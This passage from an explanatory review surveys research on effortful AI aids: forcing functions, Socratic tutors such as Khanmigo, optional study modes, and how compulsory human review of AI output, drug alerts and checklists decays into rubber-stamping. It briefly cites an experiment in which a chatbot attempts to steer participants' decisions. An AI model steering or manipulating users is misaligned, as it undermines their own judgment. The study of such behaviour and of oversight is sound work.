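A more recent comparison, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), found no effect of need for cognition on performance. Its 288 online participants accepted or rejected loan applications. Most saw a prediction from a real model, and many also saw an explanation, such as similar past applications or the changes that would have reversed the decision. The researchers measured need for cognition with six questions and split participants at the median, as in 2021.

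Among people who saw explanations, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). The estimate rules out an accuracy gap of more than about six percentage points, far less than the 23-point gap in finding the ingredient in 2021. Cau and Spano had also expected low scorers to rely on the AI's prediction and high scorers to study the explanation, but both groups said they relied most on the applicant's details, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction and confidence.

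Cau and Spano suggest that the differences may shrink as tasks become more complex. Their participants also had little experience with loans, rating it 1.83 out of 5 on average. Enjoying a problem may not help people who don't know what makes a good borrower. The experiment only partly tests the 2021 pattern, because none of its designs was a forcing function and participants didn't rate how much they liked the designs.

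In their review, Cau and Spano propose that need for cognition matters mainly when people have to do something to get the AI's help, such as open an explanation or give a first answer. Two music experiments fit this idea. When people had to open the explanations for song recommendations, the explanations made people who scored low on need for cognition more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. When the explanations were always visible, need for cognition made no difference. The nutrition results fit less well, because high scorers also did much better than low scorers with the ordinary designs.

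Other studies come closer to replicating the 2021 result on performance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations, but this finding is about explanations in general and doesn't show that these people gain more from being forced to think.

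According to Cau and Spano, a 2022 nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina found a similar difference in learning. One of its designs showed an explanation before the person decided and gave no recommendation. People with a high need for cognition learned more from it than people with a low one. That design preserves judgment, but the learning result doesn't measure how many AI errors people catch. Cau and Spano also report that Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition changed how explanations affected overreliance in their hard mazes.

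In the psychiatric violence-risk study, forcing steps failed particularly among low scorers, which may match the result of the 2021 experiment. But *AI Watchdog*, which describes the study, gives no figures for low and high scorers, so the steps may have helped high scorers or only been less unhelpful to them.

These results all concern performance, so they can't show whether people who enjoy thinking generally dislike forcing steps. The evidence on that question still comes from the 2021 ratings.

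### Expertise and the stage of the work

Experience could make people more or less likely to accept an AI that asks guiding questions. Experts may find the questions too basic, or they may be the only people who can answer them well. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (Ahn, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who make charts. Each participant brought a chart and a question about it, then discussed it for up to ten minutes each with ordinary ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, and a version called DesignMentor, in random order. DesignMentor asked about the chart's purpose and audience, pointed out weaknesses and gave hints before suggesting a solution.

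The researchers describe 24 participants: eight students, seven researchers, and nine practitioners such as data analysts and designers. Of the students, 87.5% preferred DesignMentor. Of the researchers, 50% leaned toward the ordinary chatbot, which is impossible in a group of seven. The paper's captions mention 25 participants, and the percentages fit that number if eight were researchers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages on that basis, and they also reproduce the reported test results:

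| Group | Preferred DesignMentor | Preferred ordinary chatbot | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Developing the chart (11) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluating the chart (11) | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Beginner or novice (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Intermediate (9) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced or expert (11) | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Preference for DesignMentor varied most clearly with the stage of the work. Ten of the 11 people still developing their charts preferred it, compared with two of the 11 who were evaluating theirs. If stage made no difference, a gap that large would appear in only about two of every thousand experiments. All the people exploring ideas preferred it too, but there were only three of them.

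Preference did not differ significantly by role (p = 0.498) or expertise (p = 0.235). Advanced and expert participants leaned toward the ordinary chatbot and everyone else leaned the other way, but a group of 25 is too small to tell whether that difference is real. Ahn and colleagues tested stage and expertise separately, so the difference could also reflect experienced participants bringing more finished charts.

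One participant's complaint supports the explanation based on design stage. A student who was a beginner, and so should have been well suited to a mentor, said "it felt like a waste of time for me to explain everything". The student's chart was already developed, and they would rather have had that discussion with teammates while designing it. Questions about purpose and audience are worth answering while the answers can still change the chart, so someone who wants a final check gains less from them, whatever their skill level.

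It is harder to tell who benefited, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone's chart improved. Participants did rate DesignMentor higher than the ordinary chatbot for making them aware of their own design decisions (4.16 against 2.92 out of 5) and for clarifying their goals (4.28 against 3.32). In two sessions, the chatbots gave conflicting advice, and both users followed DesignMentor. One had used violin plots, which emphasize the shape of a distribution, to show answers on an agreement scale. DesignMentor's questions led him to switch to stacked bars, which Ahn and colleagues consider more suitable. Both users were researchers with advanced skills, so people with that background can find the guidance useful even if others prefer quick answers.

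### Beliefs, attitudes and trust

People's beliefs about knowledge might also affect which chatbot they want. A student who thinks of physics as a collection of facts handed down by experts has little reason to work through a chatbot's guiding questions. *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar, 2026) tested this in an introductory physics course for future engineers at a large American university. Students filled in a 30-item survey of their beliefs about science, on which higher scores mean views closer to those of experts. The following week, before starting an online lesson on waves, they chose how its chatbot should behave. The researchers matched the two sets of answers for 1,048 students.

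| Chatbot the students wanted | Share | Average belief score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Guides first, then answers if they get stuck | 52% | 69.7 |
| Gives answers directly | 39.6% | 67.9 |
| Guides with hints and questions only | 7.6% | 68.8 |

The differences in belief scores are tiny. Students who wanted guidance first scored 1.8 points higher than those who wanted direct answers, and students who wanted only guidance did not differ significantly from either group. Chatbot choice accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. Three of the six comparisons were significant at first, but none remained so after correction for the number of tests. The survey is also a rough measure of these beliefs. On the scale for beliefs about how knowledge changes, which had one of the three initially significant differences, answers to the three questions were only weakly correlated.

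The students' choices are more informative. About six in ten wanted some guidance, but fewer than one in twelve wanted a chatbot that never gave the answer. They chose before using the chatbot, for a lesson that gave extra credit for participation and did not count toward their assessment. The researchers asked again after the lesson but report only the first choices. They also did not compare how much the groups learned, so the study covers only acceptance.

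*Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people differ in "friction disposition", a readiness to treat resistance from a tool as an invitation rather than an obstacle. In the study, six designers developed ideas with an ordinary AI tool and with three awkward versions of it. One hid every second word, one showed the words gradually, and one described its idea through a cryptic metaphor.

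Two of the six designers rejected most of the awkward versions. One of them, who had copied the ordinary tool's text word for word, said of the awkward versions, "It's just annoying." Kocaballi and colleagues argue from cases like hers that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. The 2021 experiment offers some support, since people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking followed more wrong suggestions and liked the forcing designs less. The designers who resisted, however, wanted to get through the task quickly. Both studies suggest that people who need friction can be unwilling to accept it, but they differ on who those people are.

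The evidence for a general disposition is thin. Before the tasks, the researchers judged each designer's tolerance for ambiguity from comments about AI, such as not seeing the point of "staring at a blank page". That comment already suggests how the designer will feel about a tool that withholds its ideas, so it isn't an independent prediction. Everyone also used the versions in the same order, and the other designer who resisted gave up at the last one, the metaphors, perhaps because he was tired. Both designers who resisted were working professionals, and all three students were judged tolerant. This resembles the students' liking for DesignMentor, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

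One designer produced her largest number of ideas with the metaphors, but nobody assessed how good the ideas were. The version with hidden words hardly affected her because she already scanned AI text for keywords. The same design can therefore require effort from one person and almost none from another.

In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who were better at recognizing misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's attempts to steer them, but they followed its recommendations just as often. People who trusted AI more followed more of the recommendations. Both correlations were weak (about 0.2), and participants rated their trust after the task, so the conversation may have influenced those ratings.

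### Do forcing functions widen the gap between people?

An intervention-generated inequality arises when an improvement helps an already advantaged group more than others, so the gap between them grows even if everyone gains something. For example, a free online course may teach all its students but help those with quiet homes and good laptops most.

Buçinca and colleagues treated people with a high need for cognition as the advantaged group, because earlier research had found that they get more out of demanding software. They concluded that forcing functions helped this group most and might widen the gap in performance. The size of the gap can be calculated from their results:

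| Lead of high scorers over low scorers | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision, AI wrong | −1 point | 5 points |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | −1 point | 3 points |
| Full decision, all plates | 19 points | 22 points |
| Right ingredient, all plates | 21 points | 24 points |

The gap widened on all four measures, by three to six points. But the measures score the same people's answers in different ways, so they are not independent evidence. Most of the overall gap also appeared with the explanation designs. The paper gives no results by need for cognition for people working without AI, so it isn't clear whether the AI created that gap or whether it would have existed anyway.

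The conclusion that high scorers gained more rests on their gain being significant and the low scorers' gain not being significant. The researchers did not test whether the two gains differed. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a difference as large as the one on the full decision would occur by chance between one time in seven and one time in three. The range is wide partly because the paper gives the low scorers' result as 6% in one place and 7% in another. The two groups' gains were almost equal on finding the ingredient.

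The same calculation for liking gives about one time in twenty. So the experiment is slightly better evidence that the two groups differed in how much they liked the forcing designs than that they differed in how much they benefited from them.

Even that is borderline, because the researchers compared the two kinds of design about two dozen times across the two groups. With that many tests, about one would be significant by chance even if the designs never differed. High scorers' lower liking (p = 0.03) and trust (p = 0.02) could be false alarms. Their performance gains are much less likely to be, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

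A four-item questionnaire also sorts people imprecisely, and a median split puts people with nearly identical scores in opposite groups. This blurs real differences, so the experiment could have missed a widening gap as easily as exaggerated one. The same problem affects Cau and Spano's finding of no difference. Detecting that one group gains more than another takes far more people than detecting that either group gains at all, and about a hundred in each half is too few unless the difference is large.

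Effort can also help the weaker group more, as the active sessions did in the medical school experiment. The instructor always explained the answer afterwards, so students who couldn't solve the problem still learned what they were missing. A forcing function that only asks for a first answer doesn't teach them this. If this explains the different results, a short lesson on carbohydrates before the nutrition task should help low scorers more than high scorers, narrowing the gap that the forcing designs may have widened.

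## What do people do when the effortful design is optional?

When an effortful AI aid is optional, most people try it and then stop using it. The best evidence comes from American middle schools, where an AI tutor that withheld answers was one click away during compulsory math practice. Weaker evidence suggests that people leave such aids for easier chatbots, and there is little public information on how many people choose the optional study modes in consumer products.

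### A tutor beside every exercise

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in math already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practicing on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included other practice software.

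Khanmigo was available next to each exercise. It replies with hints and questions rather than answers. Students had to practice, but they could do every exercise without writing to the tutor. For most of the trial, they had to click an icon or a suggested prompt to start a conversation.

In the second year, the researchers matched the messages of 563 students to their exercise records. Almost all of them (96%) wrote to the tutor at least once, but few did so regularly:

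| Share with at least one message to the tutor | Student at the 10th percentile | Median student | Student at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which they practiced | 9% | 33% | 71% |
| All exercise sessions | 3% | 14% | 40% |
| Exercise sessions with a mistake | 4% | 17% | 50% |

A tutor should be most useful when a student makes a mistake, but mistakes did little to make students ask for help. Students sent an average of 1.1 messages in exercise sessions with a mistake and 0.8 in sessions without one, where a session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Clicks on suggested prompts count as messages, so students typed fewer messages than the table shows.

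The messages themselves were mostly brief:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The short replies are hard to interpret because a student who types "48" may be guessing, or may have worked out the answer and typed only what the tutor asked for. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that their data can't separate the two, so the 14.5% is a low estimate of the share of messages that involved real thought.

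Among students still attending the sessions, weekly practice rose from 42 minutes in the fall to 48 in the spring, while conversations with the tutor, Khanmigo, stayed at about 2.6 a week. Unlike participants in single-session experiments, these students had months to get used to an effortful design, but they used it less per minute of practice.

Other schools have had similar trouble. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program, in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions each week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

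### Low use has several possible causes

Oreopoulos and Low suggest that the students were putting off effort whose benefit was distant, following their routines, or avoiding asking for help. These explanations fit the view that people weigh mental effort against what they expect to gain. One student's message, as the researchers paraphrase it, asked for the answer because the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about the mark.

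But the records of what students did don't include their reasons. Some students may have noticed a careless slip at once and needed no help. Others may have asked the teacher, who was in the room with only a handful of students. Still others may have been too confused to know what to ask. Khan Academy's leaders have said that many students struggled to put their questions into words, and that for most students the tutor was "a non-event". Even students who like a tutor may have little use for it.

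Because of the low use, the trial also can't show how much students would have learned if they had talked to the tutor after every mistake. The grades with Khan Academy gained about 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than the other grades, but practice alone could explain the gain, because the exercises help about as much without an AI tutor.

### Leaving for another chatbot

Students who want an answer can also get it elsewhere. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) looked for students doing this in an introductory Python course at a large American university in fall 2025. They randomly assigned each of 132 students one of four AI assistants for three short tasks, one of writing code and two of fixing it. The students had a week to finish and earned a little extra credit.

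All four assistants ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none was supposed to write a complete solution. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and two were Socratic, replying only with guiding questions. One assistant of each kind could see the problem and the student's current code, while the other could see only the conversation.

| Assistant | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | Messages per problem | Fully explained a bug afterwards |
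|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, could see the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, could not see the code | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, could not see the code | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Socratic, could see the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |

Students' ratings of the assistants for completing the tasks differed significantly across the four groups, and the Socratic assistant that could see the code scored lowest, by more than half a point. The groups did not differ significantly in how stressful they found the assistant, how correct they thought it was, or how much it helped them understand the problems. Nearly all the students passed every test on all three tasks, so the low rating reflects how the help felt rather than whether they finished.

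Oddly, students gave the lowest rating to a Socratic assistant that had more information. They may see a question as a request for information when the assistant can't see their code, but as withholding help when it can. If so, people may mind an effortful design more when they know that the AI has what they need. Alternatively, students who had to describe their problem to the assistant may have benefited from doing so. The experiment did not test either explanation.

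Of the 30 students with the lowest-rated assistant, 7 (23%) said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other three groups. This difference was not significant (p = 0.48). At the other groups' combined rate (13 of 102), about 4 of the 30 would have done this, three fewer than the 7 who did.

Across all four groups, 20 students used another chatbot. The most common reason, in 17 cases, was that the assistant didn't give enough help or was too general or inflexible. One student with the lowest-rated assistant called it "super rigid". Four complained of going in circles, including one whose Socratic assistant kept answering questions with more questions, and two said the assistant forgot what they had told it. These complaints are about getting stuck, and a student who switches chatbots after several unhelpful questions is not necessarily avoiding thinking.

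The experiment probably undercounts departures from the assigned assistant. Students were told to use it, so some may not have admitted to using another. Eastwood and colleagues also excluded students who never used it, so the count omits anyone who went straight to ChatGPT, which is the clearest way to reject the design.

There is also no sign that the students who left would have been better off staying. The Socratic groups were slightly worse at explaining the bug afterwards, but the difference was not significant. The researchers tested understanding of only one bug, immediately after the tasks, so they could have missed a benefit that appears later.

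### Study modes that users can switch off

Makers of consumer chatbots have mostly made their effortful versions optional. OpenAI's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, combined Socratic questions, hints and quizzes, and users could turn it on and off mid-conversation. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) listed this as a feature under the heading of flexibility. Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning Mode, and Google's Gemini has Guided Learning.

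ChatGPT's study mode is easier to leave than to find. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, web users turn it on by typing "@study" or searching a menu, then selecting it. They turn it off by deleting its label from the message box with a single key. Users who want a direct answer may not need to leave, because the mode may sometimes give one. The menu entry also seems to have disappeared for a while. In May 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick noticed that Study Mode was apparently gone, and OpenAI replied that typed commands still worked, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026). Low uptake would not always mean that people had turned the mode down, since some may not know it exists.

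When ChatGPT's Study Mode launched, neither parents nor schools could enforce its use, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Study Mode to boost student learning*. Administrators of some university and school accounts can now require it, and parents can set "Study hours" during which a teenager's new conversations start in Study Mode. The schedule doesn't cover existing conversations, so a teenager who wants quick answers can continue an old one.

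When OpenAI released a separate version of ChatGPT for users under 18 in August 2026, it did not make Study Mode the default. Its head of youth and families told Engadget (*ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*) that ChatGPT would instead suggest prompts related to learning, and steer users toward Study Mode when they seemed to be trying to skip their homework.

These announcements don't say how many people use Study Mode. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) gives figures for learning in general, including up to 70 million conversations a week in which people test what they know, but none for Study Mode alone. The launch post and OpenAI's description of its own experiment don't give the share of users who turn the mode on or how long they stay in it. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 7, 2026) covers only teenagers' use of the learning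 tools. There is therefore no good public estimate of how many ordinary users choose the effortful mode when they can easily use the quick one.

What students say about shortcuts is a poor substitute for evidence of what they do. Drew Bent, who works on education at Anthropic, says that students in interviews often worry that shortcuts will stunt their thinking, and some speak of "brain rot", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*. The middle schoolers in Tennessee may have had the same worry, but it would not have shown in their messages.

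### What a default can and cannot do

A default is the option that applies when a person does nothing. People often keep it because changing it takes effort, they don't notice the alternative, or they take the default as a recommendation. This may be why about half of the writers who unlocked the direct mode in Su and colleagues' essay experiment never used it.

On January 29, 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. Students previously had to click to see it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, including after mistakes, or in how much they wrote once they started. They compared the periods before and after the switch, so another change at the same time could have hidden a small effect.

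The two defaults differ in what happens when a person does nothing. In the essay experiment, a writer who did nothing stayed with a chatbot that would not write the essay, while a student who ignored Khanmigo's open window carried on with the exercise. Having the window already open saved the student a click, but the student still had to think of something to ask. Making Study Mode the default in ChatGPT would be closer to the essay experiment, because every reply would follow the effortful pattern until the user switched it off. Unlike the essay writers, though, ChatGPT users can also open another chatbot.

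A tutor can also offer help before a student asks. Asher and colleagues point out that students who use educational software often abandon an assignment after a mistake, so a tutor that waits for a question may never get the chance to help. Khan Academy has since redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, but the change came too late to be included in the trial.

A companion experiment in the same district gives some idea of what such changes achieve. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle schoolers to a practice website with or without a built-in AI tutor that guided them through their mistakes. Some students also had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The researchers expected this rule to give students a reason to use the tutor properly, since anyone who only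 copied an answer would be stuck again on the next question.

Students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, especially under the three-in-a-row rule, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test about a week later, students with both the rule and the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those with only the rule on the first kind of exercise they had practiced. That gain was only marginally significant, and there was almost no gain on the matching material they had not practiced. The rule alone made students practice more but did not clearly improve their test results.

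Getting people to use a tool more doesn't guarantee that they learn more from it. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which human tutors encouraged children to use reading software. The children used it more, but their reading scores did not improve.

### Why volunteers make an effortful mode look better

People who choose an effortful mode usually differ from those who don't. They may be more interested in the subject, already better at it, or less pressed for time. If they later do well, the mode gets credit for advantages they had before using it. This effect, called self-selection, can be large.

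Suppose that 100 students can use a study mode and 20 of them do. Those 20 are keen students who would have averaged 75 on the exam without it, while the other 80 would have averaged 60. The mode raises the score of anyone who uses it by 3 points:

| | The 20 users | The 80 non-users | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mode | 75 | 60 | 63.0 |
| With the mode on offer | 78 | 60 | 63.6 |

Users of the mode score 18 points higher than non-users, but the mode accounts for only 3 of those points, so a company that compared the two groups would overstate the effect sixfold.

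An experiment avoids this problem by randomly offering the mode to some students and comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. The difference, 63.6 − 63.0 = 0.6 points, is the effect of making the mode available. Dividing it by the share who used the mode gives the effect on users, 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 points. This division is valid only if the offer has no effect on students who don't use the mode. The result also doesn't show how the mode would affect the 80 who ignored it. They might gain less, because they lack the knowledge to answer its questions, or more, because they have more room to improve.

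Oreopoulos and Low made the same adjustment. In the second year, the grades assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.084 standard deviations on average, including students who had since left the remedial sessions. Adjusting for the roughly 61% who were taking part gives about 0.14, the figure that Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose to focus on in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is a reasonable estimate for participating students, but it counts all students enrolled in the sessions as participating, whether or not they ever wrote to the tutor. The figure describes the whole program, most of which was ordinary practice.

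Within the Khan Academy grades, students who had more conversations with Khanmigo scored slightly higher, by 0.006 standard deviations for each weekly conversation. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many skills the students had mastered. This could be because diligent students both practice more and chat more, or because chatting with the tutor helps students master skills, which then raise their scores. Since students weren't randomly assigned to chat more or less, we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

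In a 2024 article cited by Oreopoulos and Low, Laurence Holt used the phrase "5 percent problem" to describe how impressive results from educational software often come from a small minority of heavy users. Oreopoulos and Low also cite evidence that better-off families are more likely to take up optional educational help. Testimonials are even more selective. OpenAI's launch post for Study Mode quotes a college student who finally understood a difficult concept after a three-hour session, and few people who wanted a quick answer would have stayed that long.

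*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes OpenAI's own experiment, which avoids this bias by measuring the effect of being offered Study Mode. More than 300 college students prepared for exams with either Study Mode or ordinary online resources and no AI. Those offered Study Mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the two groups in neuroscience. Students varied in how much they used the mode during the 40-minute sessions, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. The company was still analyzing the data when it published these results. The experiment also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, which most people would use if they turned Study Mode off.

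Self-selection can also bias comparisons against the effortful option. Students in Tennessee wrote to Khanmigo a little more often when they had made mistakes, so comparing exercise sessions with and without a conversation could make the tutor look harmful. The size of the bias varies. Physics students who chose a guiding chatbot held almost the same beliefs about science as those who chose direct answers, but the groups may still have differed in motivation and earlier grades, which are more likely to affect exam results.

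## What happens when a review step is compulsory at work?

People can't ignore a compulsory review step the way most students ignored the optional tutor, but they can complete it without examining anything. This has long happened in hospitals with drug alerts, barcode scanners and surgical checklists. The pattern looks similar in figures from 2025 and 2026 on AI-written code and AI agents. Some compulsory checks do work, and they tend to be narrower than a general review.

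### How a check decays

Suppose the insurance company lets the AI decide claims but requires a person to approve each decision. The AI handles 100 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. The reviewer spends 3 minutes on each claim and notices half of the errors:

- time spent: 100 × 3 = 300 minutes
- errors caught: 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1

The company therefore pays for five hours of review per error caught. If the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, catching each error costs $200, so the review is worth having only when a wrong decision does more damage than that, as a wrongly refused storm claim easily could.

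Reviewers see little benefit from continuing to read the files. If they review carefully, 99 of the day's 100 decisions are right, compared with 98 if they read nothing. A manager who spot-checks ten claims will find no errors 90% of the time if the reviewer reads the files and 81% of the time if the reviewer doesn't, so the manager can't easily tell whether the reviewer is reading them.

Errors are also rare, with 49 correct claims for every wrong one. People weigh mental effort against the gain they expect from it, so after a few hundred uneventful claims, the gain from opening the next file looks close to zero.

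Reviewers get no feedback on the errors they miss. A wrongly refused customer may complain weeks later to another department, or not at all. The reviewer knows only about the one error a day they caught, so as far as they can tell, they catch everything. If they start to skim and miss more errors, they will see fewer and may conclude that the AI has improved.

Time pressure speeds this up. If the number of claims doubles and the reviewer still has five hours, each file gets 90 seconds.

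| | Errors a day | Errors caught | Review minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2 | 1 | 300 |
| The AI improves to 0.5% wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,200 |
| The reviewer skims for 30 seconds and catches a tenth | 2 | 0.2 | 250 |

As the AI improves, each caught error costs more to find, which weakens the case for reading every file. But judging a review by its cost per caught error can be misleading. In the last row, skimming looks slightly more efficient than careful reading, even though it lets through 1.8 errors a day instead of one.

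### Clinicians override most drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. In 17 studies reviewed in 2006, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Doctors' override rates for drug interaction alerts have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts on 92,272 orders in one hospital, and doctors overrode 92% of them. Three early studies that it cites found rates of 88%, 95% and 58%, and three recent ones found 91%, 94% and 96%.

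These doctors reject the computer's output, while a reviewer who approves everything accepts it. Both give the same response almost every time, whatever is on the screen.

A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts matter and doctors override 92. They miss two important alerts if the eight they act on all matter, but they miss all ten if those eight are false alarms. The 2006 reviewers thought that overriding might often be justified, and the 2023 evaluation attributes overrides to systems that produce too many clinically inappropriate alerts.

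A high volume of alerts seems to make people less vigilant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study can't show that the alerts were the cause, because the nurses reported their own vigilance at a single point in time, and busy wards could have both more alerts and more tired nurses.

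### Barcode workarounds, sensible and otherwise

Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the drug package and another on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. The computer then checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. For example, some nurses attached patients' identification barcodes to computer carts, and some carried several patients' prescanned drugs on one cart.

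When staff scan a patient's barcode on a cart instead of on the patient, the computer can confirm that the drug matches the patient's name, but nothing confirms that this patient is the one in the bed. The hospital's records will still show a complete scan.

Nurses often have good reasons to depart from the procedure. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025) reviewed interview and observation studies and found problems with the barcodes on drugs and wristbands, scanner availability and network connections. A nurse whose scanner can't read a damaged wristband has to choose between withholding a drug the patient needs and giving it without a scan. *"I know I shouldn't but …"* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes this dilemma as an inevitable tension in being a "good nurse".

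Whether a workaround is sensible depends mainly on whether it still serves the step's purpose. If a wristband won't scan and the nurse asks the patient's name and compares it with the chart, the nurse has still checked the patient's identity and has made up for a procedure that didn't allow for damaged wristbands. Scanning a barcode on the cart instead saves time by skipping the identity check.

A nurse who reports a damaged wristband gives the hospital a reason to print better ones. If everyone quietly scans a barcode on the cart instead, managers see full compliance and have no reason to fix anything. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013), a review of earlier studies, includes one in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. That workaround hides information the hospital needs to tell whether its checks are working.

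### Full compliance without better surgery

In 2009, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-point checklist for surgical teams. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, in the study that made it famous, by Haynes and colleagues, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%, even though teams did not complete every item.

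Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The rate of death in hospital or within 30 days was 0.71% before adoption and did not change significantly, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

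Hospitals had reported their own compliance with the checklist. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, considered "100%" compliance unlikely in an editorial accompanying the study. If he was right, someone had ticked the boxes while operations went on much as before. The earlier study had better results with incomplete compliance, which suggests that ticking the boxes was not what protected patients. Some people credit a change in hospital culture that came with the checklist.

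The Ontario result has other possible explanations. The death rate before the checklist was 0.71%, already lower than the 0.8% that the earlier study reached with it, so there was less room to improve. About 710 deaths among 100,000 patients is enough to detect a halving like the earlier one, but a drop of around a tenth could have been mistaken for chance. Critics also argued that three months is too short for hospitals to learn a new routine. In Longwoods, people who helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the study's method and conclusions and feared that its publication would harm patients. The study is good evidence that a mandate did not quickly deliver the large gains people expected, but weaker evidence that the checklist does nothing.

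### Approving what AI writes and does

Software companies now provide the most detailed figures on the review of AI output. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. AI wrote few of the pull requests early in 2025, but about 90% by the end of the study.

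| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, all developers | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of all pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. But people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, so silent approvals rose from about 56% to 69% of those they reviewed.

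The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful reading and either approved the extra work with little scrutiny or left it to software.

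A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure misses many defects. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so reviewers had not stopped paying attention to them.

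*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, received no review. But in projects with both AI and human authors, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the humans'. People reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans' in these projects, including those that AI also reviewed. Humans were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests, compared with 25% of the humans'.

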